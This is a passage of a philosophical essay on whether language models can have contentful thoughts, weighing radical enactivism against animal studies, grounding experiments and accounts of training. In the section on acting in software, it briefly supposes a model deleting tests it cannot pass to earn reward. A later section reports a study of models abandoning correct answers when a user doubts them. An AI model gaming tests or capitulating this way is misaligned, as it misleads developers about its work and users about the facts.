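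Kim Sterelny's *Content, Control and Display* also starts with representation but gives public signals a larger role. He suggests that our ancestors came to guide their actions by increasingly complex representations. Because they depended on cooperation, they also gained from detecting what guided other people's actions and from showing what guided their own. Suppose a woman tells her neighbours she will help them hunt tomorrow. Her words show them her plan and make her more likely to stick to it. In this way, public signals that began as displays of belief and intention came to make people's behaviour more stable. Hutto and Myin could accept that public signals had this effect, but not that representations guided action beforehand.

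### What a jay remembers

An experiment with scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it, makes the dispute easier to judge. Danón (2018) discusses it in *Neo-Pragmatism, Primitive Intentionality and Animal Minds*. The psychologist Nicola Clayton and her colleagues had the jays hide crickets on one side of a sand-filled ice-cube tray and peanuts on the other. On some trials the jays could search the tray after one day, when the crickets were still fresh. On others they had to wait four days, by which time the crickets had rotted.

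Jays normally prefer crickets. On the first two trials, most of the birds searched the cricket side first even after four days. By the third trial, every bird went to the peanut side first after the four-day wait, while most still went to the cricket side first after one day.

The jays could not see the food or tell from the tray's appearance how long it had been there. Danón argues that they must have remembered what they had hidden, where and when, and combined this with what they had learned about crickets. On her view, the jays took the crickets to be fresh or rotten, and taking something to be a certain way is having content. She adds that the jays at first wrongly expected the crickets to be fresh after four days, then corrected the mistake.

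As Danón notes, Hutto and Myin had not applied their theory to evidence of this kind, but their 2017 book offers material for a reply. They hold that an animal can remember by reliving an earlier experience, and that something in the animal can stand in for an absent object without describing that object. On this reading, seeing the tray revives the experience of hiding the crickets. Whether this draws the bird to the cricket side of the tray depends on how much time has passed and what it found in earlier trials. A jay that digs up a rotten cricket misses a meal and changes its behaviour as a result, but it need not have judged that the cricket would be fresh.

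This reading fits the results, although many psychologists would call an inner stand-in for what, where and when a representation. Danón and a radical enactivist would still disagree about why the birds changed their behaviour. Danón thinks it was because their expectation was incorrect, while a radical enactivist would say it was because the food was bad. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because whenever a jay wrongly expected a fresh cricket, it also got a bad one. A more informative experiment would swap the hidden food for something the birds like equally well and test whether they change where they search.

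Danón also describes woodpecker finches, which use twigs to get larvae out of holes. They shorten twigs that are too long and break off side twigs that would get in the way. A creature with only one fixed response to twigs would not do this. A radical enactivist could say that each combination of length and shape sets off its own response, but would still have to specify which combinations matter. If the finch represents the twig as too big for the hole, we can predict that it will also strip off plastic leaves attached to the twig. This prediction makes the representational explanation useful, though Hutto and Myin could expect the same behaviour from a bird that had learned by trial and error what fits into holes.

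### If language is not the source

If animals have content without language, content does not originate in linguistic practices. The radical enactivist argument that language models can have contentful thoughts would lose its first premise, and a model's thorough training in those practices would no longer be a special reason to credit it with thoughts.

Coelho Mollo suggests that a state's content may depend partly on the task for which an organism uses it, which offers another reason to think models could have content. Suppose researchers find that a model has an internal map of a city's streets, and that altering the map makes the model give wrong directions. Radical enactivists would say that structural likeness does not amount to content, but someone who accepts content in rats could take the finding as evidence of content in the model. But pretraining gave the model the task of predicting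 text, so it might have a map of the streets or only a summary of what people write about them.

On Sterelny's account, a language model learned human signals without first having the representations those signals displayed. Developers can turn the model into an agent that writes a plan and then acts on it, and the plan may make its later actions more consistent, as the woman's promise does for her. The model would then have learned public signals first and used them for control later, the reverse of the order in human evolution. Its words would have one function that words have for people, but this would not show that the model had anything like our ancestors' representations.

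### Language as coordinated action

Another group of critics agrees with Hutto and Myin about animals but thinks they are too conservative about language. Van den Herik's thesis *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough* (2014) makes the most thorough case, defending "really radical enactivism". It mainly argues against Hutto's earlier view that learning a language gives a person a second, linguistic mind that reasons with abstract symbols, while her basic mind stays much the same.

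Suppose you hear bottles clinking outside and go to the door to pay the milkman, but find the postman tripping over the bottles. You say, "I thought you were the milkman." You were wrong, though you had said nothing to yourself about a milkman. Hutto's earlier view cannot explain this mistake. On that view, basic minds cannot be wrong in this way, and your linguistic mind could not have made the mistake without your noticing, because Hutto held that we are aware of its judgements. Van den Herik concludes that learning a language changes how people perceive and act even when they are not using words.

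The example counts against the idea that a person has two separate minds, but not against Hutto and Myin's current view that a person has only one. Van den Herik has since joined Myin in defending that view.

Van den Herik's thesis also offers a different account of what language is for, in which words help people to coordinate what they do and think, and the meaning of an expression is what it does in a situation. If I ask a friend what she had for dinner, for example, my question guides her thoughts towards last night. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate by pointing to symbols on a board, once selected "apple" and then "chase", and ran off with an apple, grinning. He was starting a game, and his keeper had to join in to understand him, but did not need to work out what each symbol stood for.

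But van den Herik also allows that referring to things is "one of the things we can do with language". This matters because Hutto and Myin say that only some uses of words have content. If we can use words to refer to things and make claims about them, then language sometimes has content, even if its main purpose is coordination.

Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, goes further and defends eliminativism. He holds that the directedness of language is an illusion that leads us to think our thoughts are about things. Hutto and Myin reject this view, but denying all content in language would lead to it.

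### From gesture to word

In *From Deed to Word*, Moyal-Sharrock objects to the "kinks" in Hutto and Myin's story, meaning their claim that minds with content differ in kind from minds without it. She follows Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought language grows out of natural reactions such as crying when hurt. Adults who teach a crying child to say that it hurts are teaching her a new way to behave when she is in pain.

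Moyal-Sharrock takes the details from the philosopher John Canfield, who kept a diary of how his daughter learned to talk. At first, a baby raises her arms only when someone picks her up. Later she raises them to ask to be picked up, and later still she says "up". Young chimpanzees also make the first of these changes. A mother lifts her infant's arm to groom his side, and in one case an 11-month-old came and sat in front of his mother with his arm already raised. Because the child uses the word to make the same request as the gesture, Moyal-Sharrock sees the word as only a further extension of action.

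This is a convincing account of requests, but a request is not true or false. A baby who says "up" when she wants to get down has asked for the wrong thing, but she has not described the world incorrectly. Hutto and Myin find a difference in kind only where people start making claims, so they could accept every step from the raised arms to "up".

Moyal-Sharrock's second argument rests on animal deception. Small male field crickets can produce the courtship calls of larger males, and she concludes that animals can misrepresent things too. Her position differs from van den Herik's because she extends content to some animals and does not deny it to language. Hutto and Myin could answer that the call works because females have evolved to approach such sounds, so it misleads them without misrepresenting anything. Apes that hide food or conceal their excited glances are harder to explain this way,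 because they seem to adjust to what a rival can see.

If coordination is the main function of language, then fluent speech from a person or a model is not by itself evidence of content, and we would have to ask what the words do. A model's question can guide a user's thoughts just as a friend's question does, so its words would have meaning in the conversation. This would be true even if the model had no thoughts, because on this account the meaning lies in what happens between speakers.

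Van den Herik remarks in his thesis that the symbols in formal languages and digital computers are not connected to the world and so "are not meaningful". The remark concerns symbols whose meanings and rules people set explicitly. It does not obviously apply to a language model, which learns from how people have used words and produces words that affect its readers.

A later paper, *Rules as Resources* (van den Herik, 2020), argues that the norms of language depend on our ability to talk about language. For example, when a father tells his daughter "we don't call that a dog", he helps make some uses of the word correct and others incorrect. Language models also comment on the use of words, often very well. Whether their comments help maintain the norms or only repeat them depends on whether the models take part in the practice.

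### A problem for every theory

Critics including Nikolai Alksnis and Lawrence Shapiro argue that if the hard problem defeats any theory of content, it defeats them all, including Hutto and Myin's own. A community of speakers consists of creatures that make sounds, react to one another and have a certain history. If sounds, reactions and history cannot give content to one creature's states, it is hard to see how adding more creatures could help.

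Shapiro also thinks that words must get their meaning from thoughts that already have it. *From Deed to Word* quotes him asking, "how could it be otherwise?" If he is right, practices cannot be the source of content in thought. Moyal-Sharrock answers that thoughts get their meaning from the use of words. Each view is internally consistent, so the choice between them depends on which can be developed into an explanation.

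Hutto and Myin answer the general charge by saying that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals do. But Coelho Mollo points out that their criticisms of rival theories show at most that nobody has yet explained content in terms of information. If radical enactivists may rely on an explanation whose details are still missing, so may their rivals. Batisti and Vidal (2025), in *Post-Cognitivism and the Indissoluble Bonding of Languaging, Embodiment, and Thinking*, judge that enactivists who work on language still lack a coherent account of its content.

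### Wu's question about first representations

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system first comes to have representations. Wu defines a representation as a state that stands for something, that the system uses according to what it is about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards and not just an observer's. Wu argues that five families of theory, including teleosemantics and enactivism, fail to answer the question because they assume that representations already exist. For example, teleosemantics can say what a frog's inner state represents once the frog uses that state as a guide. But Wu thinks its explanation of how the frog's ancestors first came to use states as guides will assume some earlier representation, whose origin must also be explained.

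The case against enactivism is the weakest of the five. Wu writes that Hutto and Myin call the step from basic minds to minds with content the "hard problem of content", and takes this as an admission that they cannot explain that step. But Hutto and Myin direct the hard problem at their rivals, and van den Herik's thesis likewise presents it as a challenge to people who explain content in terms of information. Wu also limits the formal version of the argument to theories on which the mind has representations from the start, and says that it does not apply to versions of enactivism without representations, so radical enactivism seems to be exempt.

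Wu still provides a useful test for theories of how representation began. Such a theory must not assume that the system already has representations, and it must explain the change well enough that it does not seem arbitrary. Hutto and Satne meet the first condition if children really can share attention and respond to correction without content. They do less well on the second, because they do not explain how wanting approval leads to caring about truth.

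Wu thinks language models make the question urgent because they perform so well without clearly having gone through this change. Training gives them what Wu calls statistical encodings, compressed summaries of patterns in data. A model with only these should do badly when the usual pattern of words suggests one answer and the facts support another. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when researchers kept the logic of a task but removed its familiar associations. These results are weak evidence about current models, which reason much better. Wu does not claim to have proved that models lack representations, and the main argument does not depend on the studies.

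Wu also appeals to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed that observed correlations alone do not determine what causes what. Wu infers that a system trained on patterns in text cannot learn about causes. But people's writing includes reports of experiments, in which someone changed one thing and recorded the effect on another. A model that runs programs can also change a line of code and get back the result.

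It may be easier to explain how a language model could acquire contentful thoughts than how the first speakers did. Under Wu's first condition, a theory cannot assume representations in the system that is about to acquire them, but it can assume them in other people. A child's parents can already make true and false claims, so a theory of how she learns to make them can refer to what her parents say. A theory about a language model can likewise refer to the claims of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. To meet the second condition, it would still have to explain how a system that began by predicting what people write could come to make claims of its own.

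## Whether content requires a basic mind or humans merely start from one

Hutto and Myin's account of content starts with a creature that already deals with things around it, whereas a language model starts by predicting what people write. Critics who deny that models can have content argue that a system without a basic mind has nothing for shared practices to reshape. This rules out content in models only if every thinker must start where humans do. A basic mind might be only the human route to content, and other systems might acquire content in another way.

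### Two ways to depend on a basic mind

Builders make a stone arch by laying stones over a wooden frame. When the last stone is in place they remove the frame, and the arch stands because the stones press against one another. The frame is an enabling condition, which means it only helps to bring the arch about, and a crane might have done the same job. The pressure between the stones is a constitutive condition, which means it is part of what it is to be an arch, so no arch could exist without it.

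A constitutive condition can also be a fact about a thing's history. A forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one, but it is not money, because the central bank did not issue it.

On the enabling reading of Hutto and Myin's account, children need a basic mind to learn a language, but another kind of learner might not. On the constitutive reading, nothing without a basic mind could think that there is a fox in the garden, however well it used the words. In the present version of the constitutive reading, a thinker must have a basic mind while it is thinking. In the historical version, its thinking must have developed out of a basic mind.

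The story of how content arose in humans fits all of these possibilities. Everyone who has ever made a claim began life with a basic mind and still had one when making it. The human case alone therefore can't show whether content requires a basic mind, just as someone who had only seen arches with the frames still under them couldn't tell by looking whether the frames were holding them up. She would have to see a frame removed or work out how an arch carries its weight.

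Hutto and Myin's cautious phrase "may be a necessary platform" allows the enabling reading, but their view that making a claim is a reshaped way of responding to things favours the constitutive reading, because a reshaped response is still a response. Their premise that taking part in a practice entails being directed at things also favours the constitutive reading, if having content consists in taking part. However, they adopted that premise to explain how children enter a practice, and all their evidence for it comes from living creatures.

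The same ambiguity appears outside enactivism. *Language writ large* describes sensorimotor grounding, the connection of words to things through the senses and action, as the capacity that allows humans to form propositions with truth-values. If this is an account of what a proposition is, language models produce none, but if it only explains how humans form propositions, language models could still form them in some other way.

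### The swamp duplicate

Philosophers have relied on imagined cases because nobody can remove a person's basic mind and see whether her thoughts remain. In a 1987 paper, Donald Davidson supposed that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends, goes home and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that the copy does not recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it does not mean by "house" what he meant, because it never learned the word.

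Suppose the same thing happens to a woman who knows foxes well, except that she survives. She and her duplicate each send a neighbour the message "there's a fox by the bins". If content depends only on what a speaker can do now, both have made a claim. On the historical version of the constitutive reading, only the woman has. The present version also denies that the duplicate has made a claim, even though it ducks, reaches and flinches just as she does. Like a cell that chemists have just assembled from scratch, the duplicate has no history of selection or learning, so on Hutto and Myin's account it is not yet directed at foxes, or even at food.

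Many people find this hard to believe of something that can walk into a kitchen and make a sandwich. Defenders of teleosemantics face the same difficulty, and several accept the result because they think a theory of natural minds need not account for imaginary accidents. A radical enactivist could add that the duplicate starts learning at once, so after a few days its responses have their own history. Its first message about a fox would then have no content, but an identical message the following week might be true or false.

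A language model could also learn to write messages exactly like the woman's. Unlike the duplicate, it would have no human body but a long history with people's words. Someone who thinks the duplicate makes a claim probably thinks so because of what it can do, such as going outside to check the bins, which a text-only model cannot do. Someone who denies it because the duplicate never learned its words cannot make the same objection to the model, which learned them from people's use, though only from the written record. So neither verdict on the duplicate carries over to the model.

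Lightning could also strike a warehouse and produce a copy of the model that nobody trained. A defender of language models has to decide whether the copy's sentences have content. If they do, a history of shared practices is no more essential to content than a basic mind is, and radical enactivism would explain how humans come to have content but not what content is. If they do not, the defender must explain why a history of shared practices is essential when a history of interacting with things in the world is not. One could say that practices supply the standards that make a claim right or wrong, and that a basic mind only lets a child learn those standards. The critic will answer that a basic mind also supplies what the child's claims are about.

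### What prediction selects for

If training could give a model directedness of its own, the model would meet the condition on either reading, and the choice between them would matter less. Whether training can do this depends, by Hutto and Myin's reasoning about the frog, on which past successes explain the model's present weights.

Pretraining defines success exactly. If the network gives probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next, its error is

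−ln p

The error is about 0.11 when the model assigns the correct next token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it assigns a probability of 0.1. Training reduces this error on average, and facts about dogs or rivers affect the formula only through the text.

What people write usually matches the facts, much as small moving dots around a pond are usually flies. To find out whether training selects for predicting the words or tracking the facts, we need cases where the two differ. Suppose a thousand web pages say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and ten say that it is not. Training pushes a network towards predicting the false statement, because predicting the true one produces a larger error on the thousand pages. A frog uses the moving dot as a cue, but it gets a meal only if the dot is a fly. Pretraining rewards predicting the word that was written, and facts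 about the world are at best a cue to that word.

Those facts can be very good cues. A network that predicts written records of chess games should do better if it tracks where the pieces are, because their positions determine which moves are legal. Training might then preserve a mechanism because it corresponds to those positions. A defender could say that the mechanism is directed at the chessboard, even though training rewards only predicting the notation. Catching flies is likewise only a means, since natural selection favors it because it leads to more offspring.

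This is a fair point against any simple appeal to selection, because the theory has to pick one link in the chain from dot to fly to meal to tadpole as the target. The natural choice is the thing the creature acts on, which for a frog is the fly. A network in pretraining doesn't act on a chessboard, or even on the text, which people have already written and which its predictions don't change. So on the selectional account, pretraining makes a model directed at words at most.

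### Acting in software and in the world

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) also distinguish between learning from a record and learning by acting. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on their results. The paper examines whether different kinds of AI system can evaluate their own behaviour, and whether the standards they use are their own.

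Rafiee and Sutton answer no to both questions for language models. These models learn by imitating human text and, according to the paper, cannot judge their own outputs without an outside signal. A reinforcement learner does better on the first question because it can assess a whole course of action by what it eventually led to, whereas a thermostat registers only how far the temperature is from its setting at each moment. But people still write the reward formula, so the standard is not the learner's own.

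The negative verdict on language models assumes that they only predict text, but developers now also train many of them by reinforcement. For example, they may give a model a faulty program to repair. The model reads the files, changes a line, runs some tests and tries something else if it gets an error message. If the tests pass, the model receives a reward, and training makes the successful series of steps more likely. A model trained this way meets Rafiee and Sutton's criteria for the partial standing that they grant to other reinforcement learners.

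It also does better on the selectional account. If the reward depends only on the tests, a model that writes "I have fixed the fault" but changes nothing gets no reward, while one that changes the right line is rewarded whatever it writes. The reward now depends on what the model does to the files, and its past success with files explains its present tendencies. That makes files and programs the model's targets, just as flies are the frog's.

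Rafiee and Sutton would still say that the model lacks standards of its own, but this should not trouble a radical enactivist, because the requirement comes from life-based enactivism. Hutto and Myin explain what the frog targets without it, and the frog did not choose what counted as success.

A more serious worry is what the target is. A model that deletes the tests it cannot pass may earn the same reward as one that repairs the program. If so, its training selects for test reports without failures rather than working software. That target would disappoint the model's developers, but it would still be something the model acts on.

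The target, files, is also remote from most of what the model talks about, and success with files does not make a model directed at dogs. Yet a girl who has met dogs but never met Aristotle can think about Aristotle, which she could not do if she needed a basic responsiveness to everything she thought about. If she needs only some basic mind to start from, a model directed at files may have one. Radical enactivists have not said how much of her world a person's basic mind must respond to before language lets her think about the rest. Rafiee and Sutton also leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied.

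A robot body could bring a language model closer to having targets in the world. If engineers connected a model to a machine with cameras and an arm, the model might write "pick up the mug", and a separate control program, which learned by trial and error as the earlier mug-grasping robot did, would move the arm. The control program may then have mugs as its target, but the language model still has only words. The robot would be more like a basic mind alongside a text predictor. Rafiee and Sutton complain that many robots have this divided design, in which the body merely carries out plans made elsewhere. Hutto and Myin would have a similar complaint, because they reject the idea of contentful thinking as a separate layer.

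Engineers could instead train the whole system together, so that dropping a mug changes the same numbers that produce the word "mug". Using the word would then be part of how the robot deals with mugs. The robot would still have learned words before it learned to handle things, the reverse of the human order. That order matters on the historical version of the constitutive reading, because the robot's talk did not grow out of its dealings with things, but it doesn't matter on the present version. The only obvious reason to insist on the human order is that humans follow it.

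### Comparing models' ratings with people's

If a basic mind contributes something that text cannot replace, models without one might use words differently from people, especially words for what people sense and do. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, the largest comparison of this kind, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words and compared the results with two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500.

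The ratings covered 18 features of a word's meaning. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing it refers to is, or how easy that thing is to imagine, did not involve any particular sense or movement. Six were about how much people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The other five were about how much they experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head and torso.

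Xu and colleagues compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
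| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 was the only model to reach the benchmark on any sensory or motor feature. Xu and colleagues also looked at how each model arranged words relative to one another, such as whether it placed "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses". The models' arrangements were again closest to people's for features that do not involve the body.

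Xu, Peng and colleagues described GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. The more closely a feature was related to vision in people's ratings, the more the image-trained model tended to outdo its text-only counterpart. This relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 and about 26 per cent in Gemini's over PaLM. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), a preprint of the study, gives some of the correlations behind the first comparison. The correlation with people's visual ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect agreement. For foot and leg actions it rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58.

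The pattern is consistent with images having helped, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their makers have published little about the training. The low motor scores also do not show that a model needs limbs. Xu and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that people seldom describe their movements in words. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far one can separate language from sensory experience, given how much of that experience language already records.

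Newer models have narrowed part of the gap. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the models rated 751 nouns on features such as colour, movement and emotion, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. When asked to list freely what abstract words like "justice" bring to mind, no model scored above 0.37, although two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. The models produced too many word associations and too few feelings and inner states. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing.

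These results complicate the idea that lacking a body affects language models in a single way. Emotion was among the areas where Xu's models did best, but Chlapanis and colleagues found the clearest shortage there when models weren't told which features to consider.

Developers can also reduce the gap without giving a model any new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings. The match between the model's arrangement of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on a separate set of English words. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 in English. The improvement still came from people's bodily experience, but the model received that experience as numbers. A match with human ratings is therefore poor evidence of a basic mind.

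### What blind speakers know about colour

People blind from birth offer a different test, because they learn words for colours they never see. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, but only one of each pair benefited from being colourful. Blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that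 benefited from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out how things look from what they are for, which takes more than remembering which colour words go with which nouns.

GPT-4 made similar estimates, with an average correlation of about 0.5 with both groups. When asked about instruction manuals, it began its answer "Most I've seen usually have a base color", although it was not describing manuals it had seen. Hauptman and colleagues treat the version they tested as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's advantage to images. If Hauptman and colleagues are right about its training, the explanation of Xu's result should be reconsidered.

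Blind people's knowledge has gaps. In research that Emma Barratt summarised for the British Psychological Society, blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about the colours of objects they had never heard of much as sighted people did. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge of objects but differ in the details, most of all about animals.

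In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people blind since birth or early childhood and 17 sighted people how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense. The groups' average ratings for vision, 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, did not differ significantly, but blind participants rated touch higher, at 3.4 against 2.7. The groups agreed least about which things are visual, and blind participants rated perfume as much less visual, perhaps because they had not seen the bottles.

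Speed and colleagues asked what "people" experience because they expected blind participants to answer zero for vision if asked about themselves. Xu and colleagues switched to the same wording because the models kept replying that they had no body. Both studies therefore measured knowledge of what people in general experience, which someone could have without the experience itself.

Blind speakers can make true and false claims about colour without ever responding to colours, which counts against requiring a basic response to each thing one talks about. But this does not show that a thinker can do without a basic mind, because a blind child still handles bananas, hears her father's voice and reaches for what she wants. A text-only model has no contact with the world of any kind.

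### Which concepts a system has and whether it has content

Agreement with human ratings does not show that a model has concepts, since a printed copy of the ratings would agree with them perfectly and nobody thinks the copy has concepts. Disagreement does not settle the question either. If a model rates flowers as having little to do with smell, it may have made a false judgement, which requires content, or only produced a number that people regard as wrong, which it might do without content. The correlation with the human ratings would be the same in both cases.

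The studies can measure how closely a system's grasp of a concept resembles an ordinary person's. People differ in this too, and the speaker who confuses elms with beeches can make false claims about elms despite her poor concept of them. If models without bodies have concepts of kicking and chewing, those concepts may be thin, but this doesn't settle whether they have any.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes that if researchers can find no measurable difference between grounded and ungrounded representations, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to whether a model is a good model of the mind. That is reasonable for a scientific model, which is meant to account for what people do. But it does not rule out the historical version of the constitutive reading, which denies that the woman's duplicate has content even though the two would give identical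 ratings. No test of behaviour could support or refute that version, so its defenders have to rely on argument.

Experiments could bear on the claim that a thinker must have a basic mind while it is thinking. Researchers might train two models on the same text and train one further to act on files or objects. They could then ask both about an unfamiliar subject and supply evidence that contradicts what people usually write about it. If only the model trained to act gave up the usual answer, that extra training would have contributed something the text did not. This would help the critic, though the model might need action only to acquire this ability. The critic's case would be stronger if the model lost the ability whenever engineers cut it off from everything it could act on, even though its weights stayed the same.

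A text-only model that consistently did equally well across many subjects would support the view that humans merely start from a basic mind, because it would show that a system can adjust its statements to the evidence without one. The critic could still insist that those statements had no content, but would have to say what a basic mind would have added.

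## Whether learning from text is taking part in a practice

According to Hutto and Myin, people come to have contentful thoughts by joining practices. So even if a thinker doesn't need a basic mind, a language model might still lack contentful thoughts, because learning from what people wrote may be closer to studying their practices than to joining them.

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann think that learning from text is not taking part in a practice. In *Large Models of What?* they trace inflated claims about language models to two assumptions: that a language such as English is a complete thing, which someone could in principle model in full, and that data can capture everything essential about it. They reject both because they regard language as something people do together and never finish. They compare it to a river, since water taken out of a river is no longer the river, however much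 you take.

Some of what people do in conversation leaves no written trace, such as a pause that leads a friend to change the subject. Birhane and McGann cite research finding that someone in an ordinary conversation asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. A transcript records the question, but not that the person needed the answer to continue. Speakers also keep changing their language. When social media platforms filtered posts about death, users wrote "unalive" instead of "dead", and their readers understood. Birhane and McGann doubt that a model would invent such a word unprompted, because it has nothing it urgently needs to say.

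The record of language in training text is incomplete, but this doesn't show that a model can't take part in the practice. If no language is a complete thing, nobody has to learn all of it to join in, and a three-year-old joins in without having done so. A more serious objection is that a child adds to the practice while she learns from it, whereas training text is a fixed record that the model cannot affect.

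That objection applies to pretraining, but models now also talk with people, receive corrections and act on files and web pages. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* argues that we should look for a model's social grounding in its conversations with users, not inside the network. Users and models will misunderstand each other, as people do, but it matters more that they can resolve the misunderstandings. The paper borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between moves within a language, such as inferring one sentence from another, and transitions into language, such as saying "dog" on seeing a dog, or out of it, such as shutting a door after saying "I will shut the door". A model with a camera and tools can make some of these transitions.

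The user in a conversation with a language model is certainly taking part in a practice. Birhane and McGann say that the model is no more her collaborator than clay is a sculptor's. This comparison understates what the model does, since its output can include corrections of her mistakes. But whether the model is also a participant depends on what happens after it corrects her or she corrects it.

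### Who corrects a model, and by what standard

When a father corrects his daughter about an animal, he does so in person, he uses a standard they can both check against the animal, and she remembers what he said. No single stage of a language model's training or use combines all three features.

In pretraining, nobody corrects the model. For example, a woman might write a letter to tell her sister that the ferry leaves at ten. Years later, an automatic procedure uses the letter to adjust the network so that it better predicts what she wrote, even if the ferry really left at nine. The adjustment lasts because it changes the network's weights.

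People enter the process in post-training, when they judge the model's answers by their own preferences and by the developer's instructions, which may ask for accuracy among other things. Their judgements also leave lasting changes in the model, but they never have to defend those judgements to it. By contrast, a girl who hears "no, that's a fox" can ask why, and her father may have to look again.

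Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured one effect of this stage. They asked 13 versions of openly available models, from newly pretrained to finished, multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. Post-trained versions gave way more often, and the finished models gave way more than half the time on the answers they held least firmly.

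The models already had the habit after training on example answers, before any training on people's preferences, so ratings cannot be its only source. Preference training then weakened it in one family of models and strengthened it in another.

If post-training is a kind of upbringing, one thing it teaches is to back down. This looks like the early stage in Satne's account, when a child changes her use of a word because an adult disapproves. The pretrained models, though, may repeat an answer only because they predict documents, and a document that gives one answer usually keeps giving it. It would therefore be a mistake to credit them with standing by what they said.

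Training on checkable tasks makes lasting corrections to a model, using a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. This stage has the most independent standard of any in training, but it also involves the least social interaction, because nobody is talking to the model.

In live use, by contrast, a user and a model can correct each other and settle a dispute by looking something up, but the network's weights normally stay the same. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) therefore calls such corrections "episodic", meaning that a model accepts a correction and later makes an equally bad suggestion. If developers train a later model on the conversation, the correction has a lasting effect, but on a model that took no part in the conversation.

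### Matching a rule and following one

A defender of language models could reply that how a model learns doesn't matter. If it ends up using words correctly, it has learned the rules for using them, regardless of who corrected it.

This reply overlooks Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. Suppose a walker follows signposts to a village, and a stream beside the path runs to the same village. Both go the way the signposts point, but only the walker does so because of them, and only she can misread one. Wittgenstein asked what her following consists in. It can't consist in consulting a further rule about how to read signposts, since applying that rule would require another, and so on without end. He concluded that people follow signposts because there is a custom of using them, within which some ways of responding to them count as right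 and others as wrong. He added that thinking you are following a rule is not the same as following it.

The view that we always consult a stated rule, which Brandom calls "regulism", leads to that regress. He calls the opposite view, that following a rule is just behaving regularly, "regularism". Regularism leaves no room for mistakes, because whatever someone does fits some pattern, as John's sums did in Satne's example.

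Brandom thinks the standard comes from how people treat one another. Brandom (2018) says a speaker must know what she commits herself to by saying something, what would entitle her to say it and what is incompatible with it. If she says the shop is open, others can expect the door to be unlocked. She is entitled to say so if she has just been there. If someone points out that the shop shuts on Mondays and today is Monday, she has to give up at least one of the three claims.

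Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, applies this to language models and concludes that they only match rules. When a parent corrects a child, she treats the child as having made a commitment that he must now defend or withdraw. In Sambrotta's view, training on human ratings does not treat a model this way. It adjusts which words tend to follow others, so the only norms the model masters are statistical.

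Sambrotta then has to explain why a model's output looks so much like assertion. One proposal is that models assert things on behalf of somebody else, as a spokesman does, but in most conversations it is hard to say who that would be. Another is that models are at an early stage, like young children. Sambrotta prefers the idea that users engage in a kind of make-believe, as when a girl playing shop says "that will be five pounds" and her brother hands over a leaf. He calls the model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions even though no one who could answer for them has asserted anything.

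A statistical description of training leaves open whether the model has learned something the description doesn't mention, which weakens the argument from statistics. A neuroscientist could likewise describe a child's lessons entirely as changes in the connections between neurons, without mentioning any norms, and the child would still have learned to add.

Sambrotta's reason for rejecting the comparison with young children is easier to test, because it is a claim about what current models do. He says they lack even a partial sensitivity to norms of inference. Experiments can provide evidence about that, even if, as he says elsewhere, behaviour alone can never show that something takes part in the practice.

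### A misdated treaty

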